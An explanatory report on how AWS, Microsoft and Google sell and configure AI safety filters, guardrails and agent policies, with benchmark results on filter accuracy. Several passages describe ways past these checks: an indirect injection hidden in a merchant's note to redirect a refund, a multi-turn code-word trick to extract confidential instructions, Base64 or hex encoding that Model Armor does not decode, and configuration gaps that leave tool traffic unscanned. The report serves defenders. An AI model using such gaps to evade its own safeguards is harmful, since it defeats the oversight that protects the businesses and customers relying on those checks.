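# Safety as a service: how cloud platforms sell and enforce AI safety controls for enterprise customers

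## What cloud platforms sell, and who controls which safeguard

Companies that build products on large AI models often buy access to them from a cloud provider, which hosts the models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this access through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry on its Azure cloud, and Google through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, called Vertex AI until April 2026. All three also sell safety controls for the models. These include filters on the text that enters and leaves a model, rules on what an AI system may do with other software, tests for failures, and policies that a head office can impose on every department at once.

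The filters alone cover many risks. Microsoft sells detectors for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, for attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, for answers that stray from their source documents, and for copyrighted text. Google's filtering product, Model Armor, includes a check for sensitive data (Google Cloud, *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*). A guardrail is a configured set of such checks that runs outside the model, on the model's inputs, its outputs, or its requests to other software. Each check in a Microsoft guardrail specifies a risk to look for, the points at which to scan for it, and whether to annotate the text or annotate and block it when the risk is detected.

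Suppose a bank runs three applications on rented models. A chat assistant answers questions on its public website. Fraud investigators use a model to read scam messages, threats and forged letters. The third application issues refunds using an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the payment and sends the money back. One safety setting will not suit all three applications. A filter strict enough for the public assistant may block a threat that an investigator wants summarised, and no filter for violent or hateful language will catch the refund agent's worst mistake, which is a correctly formatted payment to the wrong person.

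### Who can set what

Responsibility for the bank's safeguards falls to several parties, and only two of them work at the bank.

The **model developer**, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the model, which shapes what it will help with and what it will refuse. The developer can also reserve some uses for customers it has vetted. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, by default restrict cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Anthropic's scheme for lifting those restrictions for verified organisations reached Google's platform in September 2026 in preview, the stage before general availability. The bank would have to pass that verification before its fraud desk could get this kind of help from Claude.

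The **cloud provider** sets the default safeguards and decides who may change them. Google is both the developer and the cloud provider for its Gemini models. Microsoft gives models a guardrail named Microsoft.DefaultV2 unless the customer assigns another. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the harm filters entirely for models that Azure sells directly. Providers also screen customers' use for breaches of their terms, which is called abuse monitoring.

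Inside the bank, the **central administrator** is the team that sets rules for all departments. Its main tool is a baseline policy, the minimum set of controls that every application must carry. AWS calls this an enforced guardrail. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, the administrator names a guardrail in the organisation's management account, and AWS applies it to model calls in the accounts underneath, which cannot modify it. Google calls the baseline a floor setting. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, only people with a particular administrative role can make changes, but a project can replace or disable the floor it inherits, so how firmly the baseline holds depends largely on whom the bank gives that role.

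The **application team** builds one product on the model. It chooses the model, writes the instructions and adds its own guardrails. A provider can split authority between this team and the central one. For example, Google made a feature generally available in October 2026 that lets a model operate a computer and asks for human confirmation before certain actions, such as a financial transaction. According to Google Cloud, developers can override particular confirmations, while administrators can make guardrails mandatory across the organisation. At the bank, the refund team might want fewer interruptions, and the central administrator might refuse.

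The **end user** is the bank's customer, or the investigator at the fraud desk. End users configure nothing, but they supply the text that the safeguards must handle, and some will try to misuse the system. What one user does can affect the whole application. Since November 2026, Google Cloud has let companies with many users include an anonymous identifier for each user in their requests, so that Google can trace a violation to one person and has less reason to act against the company's entire project.

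### One request from the user to the model and back

Four layers of safeguards lie between a customer's question and the answer:

- behaviour that the developer trained into the model
- classifiers that the developer runs around it
- filters that the cloud provider switches on by default
- guardrails and rules that the customer sets up

A request does not meet them in that order, and it meets some of them more than once.

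Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the bank charged her twice for one train ticket. The bank's application puts the team's instructions before her message and sends both to the cloud platform, which runs its input checks on the text before passing it to the model. On Azure, the provider's default filters and the customer's guardrail are largely the same system. The default guardrail runs until someone at the bank assigns another.

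The main control at this point is the content filter, a classifier that scores text or images for one kind of harm and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Microsoft offers Low, Medium and High thresholds for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the names are easy to misread. A filter set to Low blocks the most, because it flags content of low severity and everything worse. Yet Microsoft's documentation has labelled Low the least restrictive level, so an administrator who relied on that label to choose a lenient filter would get the strictest one.

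The filter will make two kinds of error at any threshold: blocking harmless content (a false positive) and letting harmful content through (a miss). It would be a false positive, for example, if the customer wrote that bank charges are killing her and the violence filter stopped the message. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, so the fraud desk and the public assistant would choose different thresholds.

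Other detectors at the input look for prompt attacks, which are text meant to make a model ignore its instructions. In a direct attack, the user types the text. Microsoft defines an indirect attack as one in which somebody hides the text in third-party material that the model will read, such as an email or a document.

Text that passes these checks reaches the model, where the developer's safeguards apply. The bank can steer the model's trained behaviour with instructions, but it did not choose that behaviour and cannot inspect it. The developer may also run its own classifiers on the traffic to catch uses it considers too dangerous to leave to the model's training. A refusal can look much the same from the outside whether the model or a classifier produced it, so an application team whose product has stopped answering may have to ask the developer why.

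To check the complaint, the agent makes a tool call, a structured request for an action outside the model, in this case a query to the bank's payments database. The returned record includes a note from the merchant. If a dishonest merchant has written an instruction in that note to refund some other account, this is an indirect prompt attack, and it reaches the agent without passing through the input check. Microsoft supports scans of tool calls and tool responses as well as inputs and outputs, though it has described the two tool scans as previews for agents only. They also run only if the agent's own guardrail includes them. That guardrail entirely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so if the refund team set it up to scan only inputs and outputs, the merchant's note would go unscanned.

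Next the agent proposes the refund, which is another tool call. Tool calls must pass through a gateway, which applies the bank's rules. Amazon explains that with the AWS product for this, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, teams describe in ordinary language which tools and data an agent may use, what it may do with them and under what conditions. The bank might write that the agent may refund only the card that made the payment, and only up to a fixed sum. David Richardson, the AWS vice president for AgentCore, said in VentureBeat's *aws goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in agentcore* that the policy sits between the agent and its tools, whereas fine-tuning often builds a rule into the agent. So even if the merchant's note completely misleads the model, the payment to the wrong account must still satisfy a rule that the note cannot change.

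If the call passes, the money moves, the model writes a reply, and the output filters scan the reply before the customer sees it.

When the bank switches to another developer's model, the trained behaviour and the developer's classifiers change immediately. The bank can keep its own guardrails, but they do not always carry over automatically. Google Cloud, for example, applies floor settings directly to traffic with Gemini models and with Google's own tool servers. A team that moved from Gemini to Claude on the same platform would therefore need another way to apply the same filters, such as sending its traffic through Google's gateway for agents.

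### What the products are called

The providers rename these products often. The names below were current in late 2026.

| Provider | Filtering | Central policy | Agent rules | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Enforced guardrails, set through Bedrock policies in AWS Organizations | Policy in AgentCore; AWS Greenlight (preview) | AgentCore Evaluations |
| Microsoft | Foundry Guardrails | Azure Policy, with results in the Foundry Compliance dashboard | Agent controls | Safety Rubric Evaluators; AI Red Teaming Agent |
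| Google | Model Armor | Model Armor floor settings | Agent Gateway with access policies; semantic governance policies (preview at launch, June 2026) | Gen AI evals |

Products in the same column do roughly the same job but are not interchangeable. They differ most in the central policy column. A floor setting at Google fixes minimum detection settings for Model Armor, and an enforced guardrail at AWS applies one set of filters to many accounts. Azure Policy covers more. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* lists rules that require certain filters, as well as rules on which models a department may deploy, which types of agent and tool it may use, and which outside addresses its agents may contact. A bank that wanted to restrict all of these at AWS or Google would need more than the product in this column.

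Google and Microsoft both offer fixed rules and language-model judgement for controlling agents. Google's access policies test fixed conditions, such as the name of the tool or the web address it contacts. Its semantic governance policies are written in plain English, and a language model checks each proposed tool call against them and against the user's request. Microsoft's agent controls combine fixed rules, classifiers and language-model judgements in one engine. A fixed rule always produces the same result for the same call, which matters for a refund limit, but a rule such as "do not pressure the customer" requires some kind of judgement.

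Evaluation products grade or attack a system instead of guarding it. Amazon (2025) launched AgentCore Evaluations with 13 ready-made evaluators for qualities such as correctness and safety. Microsoft pairs its evaluators with a red-teaming agent, which attacks a system on purpose to test it.

### From moderation filters to rules for agents

Built-in moderation came first. The filter in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, is typical: it uses Microsoft's Content Safety classifiers to screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Such filters check only text and cover one application at a time, which became more of a problem as companies gave models tools and used them in many departments. On 2 December 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) introduced Policy, which intercepted every tool call at a gateway.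 Amazon stressed in *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) that the controls were deterministic and operated outside the agent's code. Central enforcement followed on 3 April 2026, and administrators no longer had to configure guardrails account by account, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026).

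Google added to its agent controls over the same year. Google Cloud made its Agent Gateway generally available on 18 June 2026 and Model Armor on the gateway generally available on 24 June. It released semantic governance policies in preview on 29 June and made access policies generally available on 31 August. On 18 November, Microsoft grouped its guardrails, agent controls, evaluators and compliance reports under the name Foundry Safety. AWS announced Greenlight at its annual conference on 1 December (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Greenlight checks each tool call against rules that the customer has approved. It first uses automated reasoning to find conflicts and gaps in those rules. Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to prove that a rule holds in every case the system represents. Greenlight's first users, including Delta Air Lines and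 the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, were still planning to use it (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

By then, cloud providers had also begun to offer safety controls for agents running outside their own platforms. Microsoft's controls can be used with agents that run outside Foundry, and in November 2026 Google opened a limited preview of a gateway for agents on other companies' infrastructure, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. A bank could soon rent its model from one provider and the controls for its refund agent from another.

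## How content filters and prompt-attack detectors decide

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's public assistant, "I could strangle whoever invented this fee." A person would recognise this as a complaint, but a content filter converts it into a few numbers and compares them with settings that someone at the bank had chosen. That comparison determines whether the customer gets an answer.

### From text to decision

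Software first cuts the message into tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A token is about four characters, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, then scores the message for each kind of harm. AWS has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. One statement can score in several categories. An example in AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* rates high for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content.

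The guardrail compares each score with the threshold for its category and blocks the message if any score crosses its threshold. For the strangling remark, the classifier might report violence with low confidence. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows the record a guardrail returns in a case like this, with violence detected at low confidence and the filter strength set to high. At that strength, the filter blocks the text. If the bank lowered the strength to medium, the score would be the same, but the customer would get her answer.

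The action taken after a detection is a separate setting. On AWS, "block" replaces the text with a message the customer company wrote in advance. "Mask" swaps a piece of personal data for a label such as {NAME} and lets the rest through. "Detect" only reports the finding. AWS introduced this last mode in April 2025 so that teams could try out a guardrail before enforcing it (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications*, 2025). Google Cloud recommends starting any new policy in its equivalent mode, "inspect only", though this yields nothing unless the team has also turned on logging. Microsoft can annotate a model's traffic without blocking it but doesn't offer that option for agents, so a team on Azure can't use annotation to try out an agent's guardrail on live traffic.

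Detection and blocking can also happen in different software. Model Armor returns a verdict, and the service that called it must do the blocking. AWS separated the two completely in June 2026 with an interface called InvokeGuardrailChecks. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* specifies that the interface does not block, pass or redact anything. It returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0 for each category, as the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod showed in a hands-on account. The application team writes the code that acts on the score. The refund team could block at 0.9, ask the user to confirm at 0.6 and log everything lower. This is more flexible than three named levels, but a mistake in the team's code can leave the application unprotected even when the classifier is right.

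### Why "high" is strict at AWS and lenient at Google

The three companies use the same words for different quantities. Microsoft's levels measure how harmful the content is, while Google's measure how confident the classifier is that the content breaks a rule. AWS also measures confidence, but its customers set the strength of the filter, and a stronger filter blocks content at lower confidence.

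| Setting | Microsoft (severity) | Google (confidence) | AWS (filter strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Flags low severity and above: strictest | Flags low confidence and above: strictest | Blocks only high-confidence matches: loosest |
| Medium | Flags medium severity and above | Flags medium confidence and above | Blocks medium- and high-confidence matches |
| High | Flags only the most severe content: loosest | Flags only near-certain violations: loosest | Blocks low-, medium- and high-confidence matches: strictest |

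A bank that moved from AWS to Google and copied "High" across would go from the strictest setting to the loosest.

Copying a "medium" setting from one filter to another can still change the results, even though medium is in the middle of every scale. Suppose a customer reports that another customer shoved him in the queue. The message clearly describes violence, but the violence is mild, so a severity filter set to medium would probably let it through, while a confidence filter set to medium might block it. Now suppose someone writes that it would be a shame if the Mill Road branch burned down. This may not be a threat, but if it is, it is a grave one, so the confidence filter is more likely than the severity filter to let the message through.

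The categories do not match either. Google's four adjustable categories are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, so the bank has no Google filter labelled "violence" or "self-harm" to which it could transfer its Azure settings. Terms also vary within a single company. AWS's ordinary filters grade confidence, whereas its newer interface returns what Classmethod lists as a "severityScore" for harmful content and a "confidenceScore" for personal data. Microsoft, which mislabels its strictest level as the least restrictive, repeats the mistake in its troubleshooting advice by attributing unwanted blocking to a level set too high. An administrator who responded by moving from High to Low would block more. Running the same few dozen messages through the old and new settings is a more reliable way to translate them than reading the labels.

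For text models, Microsoft sets the filters for all four harm categories to medium by default, on both the prompt and the answer. For image generators, it sets them to low, which is stricter. Google suggests starting the hate speech and harassment filters at High, its loosest level, and the prompt-attack filter at Medium. It advises against "Low and above" for general harmful content because that level blocks too much harmless text, but says it may suit attack detection where missing an attack would have serious consequences. Customers cannot turn off Google's filter for child sexual abuse material.

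No setting on these scales solves the fraud desk's problem. A blackmail letter is severe, and any decent classifier will be confident about it, so it will trigger the filter even at the loosest level. The investigators need the filter either to report such letters without blocking them or to be turned off for that category.

### Telling an attack from an instruction

Prompt attacks are harder to classify than violent language because the same words can be legitimate or hostile depending on who wrote them. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank's application, where the application team's instructions tell the model that it is a polite banking assistant, while an attacker's message tells it that it is a chemistry expert and asks how to make sulfuric acid. Both texts assign the model a role and a task, so a classifier given only the text could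 easily flag both.

AWS addresses this by having the application wrap the user's text in a pair of tags. The filter then checks only the tagged text and ignores the team's own instructions. But if the tags are missing when an application uses InvokeModel, one of the basic commands for running a model on Bedrock, or its streaming version, AWS does not filter prompt attacks at all, even if the team has switched the filter on and set it to high.

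AWS divides these attacks into three types. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the refusals that the developer trained into the model. A prompt injection is an attempt to replace the application team's instructions. Prompt leakage is an attempt to extract those instructions, for example by asking the model to repeat everything above the user's message. Customers can run a separate check for each type through the new interface, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). That could help the bank, which might respond more urgently to an attempt to take over its refund agent than to a curious question about the agent's instructions.

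Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, reports only whether it detected an attack, with no severity level to adjust. It checks separately for direct and indirect attacks, and it scans both user input and tool responses for the indirect kind. The defaults Microsoft lists for text models in the older version of its Foundry portal include the check for direct attacks but not the one for indirect attacks. A team whose agent reads material from outsiders should confirm that the check for indirect attacks is on.

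The attacker can also encode the text. Model Armor does not decode Base64 or hexadecimal, two common ways of rewriting text as letters and digits. Many language models can decode both, so a model may follow an instruction that the filter could not read. Model Armor also does not screen images embedded in files, though it can screen an image sent on its own. If a forged letter reaches the fraud desk as a photograph pasted into a Word document, Model Armor will check the typed text around the photograph but not the letter.

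### Topics, words, personal data and sources

A guardrail can hold other kinds of check, and some of them work quite differently from a harm classifier.

A denied topic is a subject that the application team describes in ordinary language, such as "advice on which shares to buy". A classifier then judges whether a message fits the description. Google gives the example of a support assistant that must not discuss competitors. Because the check works on meaning, it can catch a request that avoids the obvious words, but its boundaries are also vague. For example, a customer who asks how to open a share-dealing account may or may not trigger the check on share advice. In November 2025, AWS extended its denied topics, harm filters and personal data checks to computer code, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025).

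A word list is simpler. It matches exact words or phrases, so it always gives the same result and an administrator can see why it fired. But it misses deliberate misspellings and ignores context. If the bank listed a rival's name to keep the assistant from discussing competitors, the list would also block a customer who wanted to transfer money to an account at that rival.

Personal data checks look for items such as names, email addresses and card numbers. AWS's version reports each item's position in the text, so an application can remove the item and keep the rest of the sentence. Google offers a basic and an advanced configuration. The basic one covers six types of data, including card numbers, US social security numbers and US taxpayer numbers, and it can find them but not remove them. A European bank would need the advanced configuration to cover its own countries' identity numbers.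 Masking can break an application that needs the data. For example, the refund agent cannot look up a payment if the guardrail has replaced the account number with a label before the agent reads it.

Google also checks web addresses against known threats, but only the first 256 in a prompt or response. That limit is high enough for a chat message but may be too low for a long log file.

A grounding check compares the model's answer with the source material that the application supplied. If the bank's fee schedule lists a £5 charge for a replacement card and the assistant tells a customer that the card is free, the check should flag the answer. It cannot detect errors in the schedule. If the bank raised the charge last week and nobody updated the document, an answer of £5 would still pass. Microsoft's version is in preview and works for models but not for agents, although an administrator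 can still add it to an agent's guardrail, with no effect.

### Where the checks run

Microsoft's guardrails can scan at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. Microsoft lists twelve risks and can check agents for ten of them. The many combinations of risk and scanning point make it easy to leave one out.

Microsoft's documentation gives an example using the violence filter. A company deploys a model and sets the filter to High for user input and output. It then builds an agent on that model and gives the agent its own guardrail, with the violence filter at Low, the strictest level, for input and output and no violence control for tool traffic. Since the agent's guardrail replaces the model's, the filter scans the user's question and the final answer at Low, but it does not scan what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool returns.

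The filter might block the message from the customer who wrote about strangling someone, while a real threat in a document that the agent fetched would reach the model unchecked. A scan of only the final answer would also miss an abusive message that an agent sent to a merchant through an email tool call before giving the user a polite answer.

In June 2026, AWS also began letting customers run its guardrails at the gateway that an agent's calls pass through. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the guardrails check the input to every tool, agent or model behind the gateway and the output of every action that the rules allow. Protection then depends less on how each team configured its own agent, provided that the agent's traffic goes through the gateway.

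### Streaming, delay and price

Chat applications usually stream a reply, showing each few words as the model produces them, but an output filter needs enough text to classify. The application can hold back each passage until the filter has checked it, which makes the reply arrive late and in bursts. Alternatively, it can show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it, but the customer may already have read it. Masking a card number works only with the first method, because the second shows the number before the filter has checked it. Checking shorter passages reduces the wait but can split a card number or a threat in two, so that neither half looks suspicious.

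A check adds delay when something has to wait for it. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, runs the input check at the same time as the model and cancels the model's work if the check fails. The output check has to come afterwards, and if it fails, the customer has already paid for an answer that nobody will see. TrueFoundry does not run a tool while its call is being checked, because the tool may do something irreversible, such as make a payment. These delays add up for agents. If each check took a tenth of a second, an agent that made twelve tool calls, with a check before and after each, would spend 2.4 seconds waiting.

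Providers charge for filtering by the amount of text. Google counts the tokens in prompts and responses, does not charge for data that the filters skip, and offers a free tier. Each filter also has a token limit, so a team with long documents should check how much of each document the filter covers.

Charging for scans by length gives teams a reason to skip the riskiest text. Suppose the refund agent reads a complaint of 800 characters, fetches a payment history of 20,000 and writes a reply of 600. The history makes up 93% of the text to scan, so a team trying to cut costs would be tempted to exempt it. But the history contains the merchants' notes, where an outsider could hide an instruction.

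### Attacks spread over a conversation

Google says Model Armor judges each prompt and response on its own, with no record of the conversation, so an attacker can split an attack across several messages. For example, a user might propose a word game in which "blue" stands for the assistant's confidential instructions. A few messages later, the user asks about the weather, and then asks the assistant to write out blue in full. The last message is harmless by itself, but the model has the whole conversation as context and may comply.

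Judging each message on its own also causes false positives. "Ignore the generated files" is an everyday request to a coding agent, but it resembles the classic opening of a prompt attack. Only the context shows that the user is talking about files.

On 29 November 2026 AWS announced stateful guardrails, which take earlier messages into account. According to AiSeek's summary of the announcement, *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the application sends its own instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation along with the new message. AWS's service then selects the parts of that history relevant to the new message and uses them to judge it.

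This selection may be partly meant to reduce how much text the filter processes. In a 20-message conversation, a filter would process 20 messages if it checked each one once, but 210 if it reread the whole conversation every time a message arrived.

The preview contains two checks. The first looks for prompt attacks, including those spread over several turns or hidden in tool output. It is also meant to stop flagging ordinary requests like the one about generated files. The second looks for security threats in users' prompts and agents' tool calls. It can flag a connection to an internet address that AWS lists as malicious, a command that would expose passwords or give the agent more privileges, or a call that breaks a security principle given what has happened in the session. When this second check runs before a tool call, the application can stop the call, ask the user to confirm it, or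 just log it.

Both checks use InvokeGuardrailChecks, so the application decides how to respond to the results. The application also has to supply the conversation history. If the bank's code sends only the last three messages, an attack that began one message earlier will be as hard to detect as before. AWS restricts the preview to approved customers in two US regions, and the announcement gave no figures for attacks caught or false positives avoided. The design addresses a real weakness, but there is no public evidence yet of how much it helps.

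### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. The detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests.

Suppose a detector screens 1 million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. It catches 900 attacks and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are therefore real. If a staff member spent one minute on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 181 hours. If the guardrail blocked every flagged request automatically, it would turn away 9,990 harmless requests to stop 900 attacks.

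The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Case | Alarms | Real attacks among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,890 | 900 | 8% |
| Detector catches every attack | 10,990 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 1,899 | 900 | 47% |
| 100,000 of the requests are attacks | 99,000 | 90,000 | 91% |

Catching every attack would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct, because the false alarms come from the huge number of harmless requests. Cutting the false positive rate helps far more. The last row matters when reading a seller's test results, because test collections often contain far more attacks than real traffic does. With an even mix of attacks and harmless requests, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms, compared with 8% at the bank.

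One way to increase the share of alarms that are real is to run a second detector after the first and act only when both raise an alarm. If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 810 real attacks and about 100 harmless requests would trigger both, so 89% of the alarms would be real, but the system would miss 90 more attacks. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to misclassify the same sentences.

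False positives are a bigger problem for agents than for chat assistants, because one agent task involves many checks. Suppose an agent issues refunds, each refund involves 20 checks, and each check wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps. That error rate may be tolerable in a chat assistant, but if the errors are independent, it would interrupt about 18% of legitimate refunds at least once.

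## How often the filters are wrong

The detector in the last example caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. In independent tests, the filters that Microsoft, AWS and Google sell have generally done worse. Their results also vary so much with the subject, the language and the settings that no single accuracy figure describes any of these products.

### Two cloud filters on a bank's own risks

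A bank needs to know whether a filter recognises fraud as well as threats and slurs. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters, including Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, against rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields. For finance, it used 706 rules from five bodies, including the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. These rules cover money laundering, market manipulation, sanctions evasion and similar offences.

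The researchers had language models with weak safety training write messages that broke each rule. A model then made a harmless version of each message by changing as little as possible, so a request for help hiding a bribe might become a request for help detecting one. A filter that reacts only to the topic will get one message in each pair wrong.

The table scores each filter out of 100 on recall and F1. Recall is the share of harmful messages that a filter catches. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by dividing twice their product by their sum. The table includes Granite Guardian, a free filter from IBM, for comparison.

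| Field | Azure AI Content Safety (F1 / recall) | Bedrock Guardrails (F1 / recall) | Granite Guardian 3B (F1 / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.0 / 0.0 | 64.1 / 53.0 | 90.4 / 86.0 |
| Law | 0.6 / 0.3 | 46.0 / 33.1 | 80.2 / 74.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.3 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 79.7 | 85.0 / 90.0 |
| Streaming services | 20.7 / 13.2 | 45.1 / 34.3 | 71.9 / 82.5 |

Azure probably scored zero in finance because a polite request for help with money laundering fits none of its four harm categories. AWS's Bedrock has a category for misconduct, which may account for much of its lead. But missing categories can't explain the whole gap. Azure's filter should cover hate speech that breaks Instagram's rules, yet its F1 there was 33, compared with 60 for Bedrock and 89 for the best filters in the test.

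Bedrock's F1 in finance also varied widely around its average of 64. On rules from the US Treasury, it ranged from 33 for one type of risk to 97 for another. The average would therefore be of little use to a bank that mainly worries about one kind of fraud.

Azure wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless messages about YouTube's rules, Bedrock 9.3% and IBM's Granite Guardian 55.6%, though Granite Guardian also caught far more harm than the other two. These harmless messages are deliberately difficult, so all three filters should produce fewer false positives on ordinary questions about card fees.

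F1 can hide this trade-off. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small open filter from Meta, flagged 44% of the harmful messages about streaming services and about 45% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. Bedrock flagged 34% of the harmful messages and only 9% of the harmless ones, yet its F1 was lower, at 45.1 compared with 46.5 for Llama Guard. When half of a test set is harmful, random flags are right half the time, so a filter can get a respectable F1 just by flagging many messages. A buyer should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false positive rate separately.

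Most filters also did better when they saw a whole conversation. Kang and colleagues left out five very weak filters and compared the other 14 on conversations and single messages. Twelve scored higher on conversations than on single messages when the topic was code, and 13 did when it was cybersecurity. This supports AWS's reason for building stateful guardrails, though the comparison didn't test that product. In a separate test of deliberate evasion, the five strongest filters let through between 20% and 93% of the harmful messages they had previously blocked. None of those five filters came from AWS, Microsoft or Google.

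### The same filter in another language

A bank with customers abroad may apply one filter to several languages. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Model Armor and other filters, but not Bedrock, in English and seven South-East Asian languages. For one part of the test, they took 349 harmful and 251 harmless prompts from existing English collections, translated them by machine and had fluent speakers correct the translations. That part therefore uses the same 600 prompts in every language.

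Their main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a filter's scores separate harmful from harmless prompts across all thresholds. A perfect score is 100. Azure scored 80.0 in English and averaged 74.5 in the other languages. Model Armor scored 79.1 in English and averaged 72.5 in the others.

A company runs its filter at one threshold, and there the drop is much larger than six or seven points. Tasawong and colleagues also give each filter's F1 and false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Those two figures and the number of prompts are enough to calculate the share of harmful prompts that each filter caught.

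| Language | Azure: harmful caught | Azure: harmless flagged | Model Armor: harmful caught | Model Armor: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42% | 7% | 50% | 16% |
| Thai | 23% | 6% | 48% | 19% |
| Tagalog | 16% | 3% | 31% | 17% |
| Burmese | 12% | 6% | 25% | 18% |

Azure caught 42% of the harmful prompts in English but only 12% of the same prompts in Burmese. Its scores still partly separated harmful Burmese prompts from harmless ones, but far fewer harmful prompts reached the threshold. A lower threshold for Burmese might catch some of the prompts it missed. A company that sets one threshold for every language will protect some customers much less than others.

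In another part of the test, native speakers wrote pairs of harmless and harmful prompts about local festivals, landmarks, public figures and other topics. Both cloud filters handled these fairly well. Azure scored 88.5 in English and 83.1 in the local languages, so unfamiliar names alone did not hurt its performance much.

They scored far lower on requests for articles that encourage people to break local norms, for example by touching a Buddhist monk without permission. Azure scored 37.6 in English and Model Armor 40.1. The drop from the earlier 80 is partly due to the mix of prompts. Only 22% of these are harmful, so random scoring would earn about 22, compared with about 58 on the translated prompts. Azure's English score was about 15 points better than chance here and about 22 points better on the translated prompts.

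Mistakes are also harder to define in this part. Four people labelled each prompt as safe, sensitive or harmful, and they often disagreed. One sensitive request was for a letter to the King of Thailand criticising the Thai government. Just over half of the prompts were labelled sensitive, and the researchers counted all of these as harmless. A company that wanted to block such requests would score the same filter differently.

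Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, ran a similar test for Singapore. They collected 1,341 messages in Singlish, a local form of English, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The 13 filters they tested performed significantly worse on these messages. However, the test puts five of the filters, including those of AWS and Microsoft, at a disadvantage against the others, because language models wrote 293 of the messages to fool those five and the researchers kept the attempts that worked.

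### Why one test can contradict another

ShieldGemma, a family of open filters from Google, looked too lenient in some tests and too strict in another. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison across several collections of test data, its 9B version missed 50% of harmful items and wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless ones. On the finance rules of Kang and colleagues, it caught just 1% of harmful messages. But in *TRACE* (2026), which covers the prompts, written reasoning and answers of reasoning models, the ShieldGemma filters wrongly blocked harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content. An application team that read only one of these tests could misjudge how strict ShieldGemma is.

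The choice of metric can also change how filters rank. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper by the makers of the filter of that name, compares it with its rivals, first on F1 and then with each filter's threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless items. The two rivals that came closest on F1 were not the strongest at the 5% limit. The second comparison is more useful to a customer who can tolerate only a certain number of false positives. Both comparisons need independent confirmation, because the company was testing its own product.

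Providers' advertised figures are harder to interpret. AWS advertises that Bedrock Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful multimodal content, meaning images as well as text. Kang and colleagues, who tested only text, found that it caught between 27% and 80%, depending on the field. These results are compatible because the material was different and "up to" describes the best case. But a blocking rate means little without the false positive rate at the same setting, since a filter that blocked everything would also block all harmful content.

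### From a test score to a live product

Kang and colleagues ran every filter in its default configuration. This is a fair test of what a customer gets without customizing anything, but it may understate what a careful customer could achieve. For example, a bank on Bedrock could define money laundering as a denied topic, but nobody has published how much that would raise the filter's score in finance.

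Thresholds alone can make a large difference. Tasawong and colleagues tried a range of them on two open filters, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. F1 peaked when the filters flagged anything scoring above about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. But finding the best threshold requires labelled examples from the application itself, which most teams do not have when they launch.

The products have also changed since these tests. The results for Azure, Bedrock and Model Armor date from 2025, before AWS introduced its interface that returns numerical scores or announced stateful guardrails. Newer versions can also be worse in some categories. Across four versions of Llama Guard, average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29 to 61, but F1 for hate speech fell from 78 to 73 between the third and fourth versions. An application team that depends on one category should retest it after an update.

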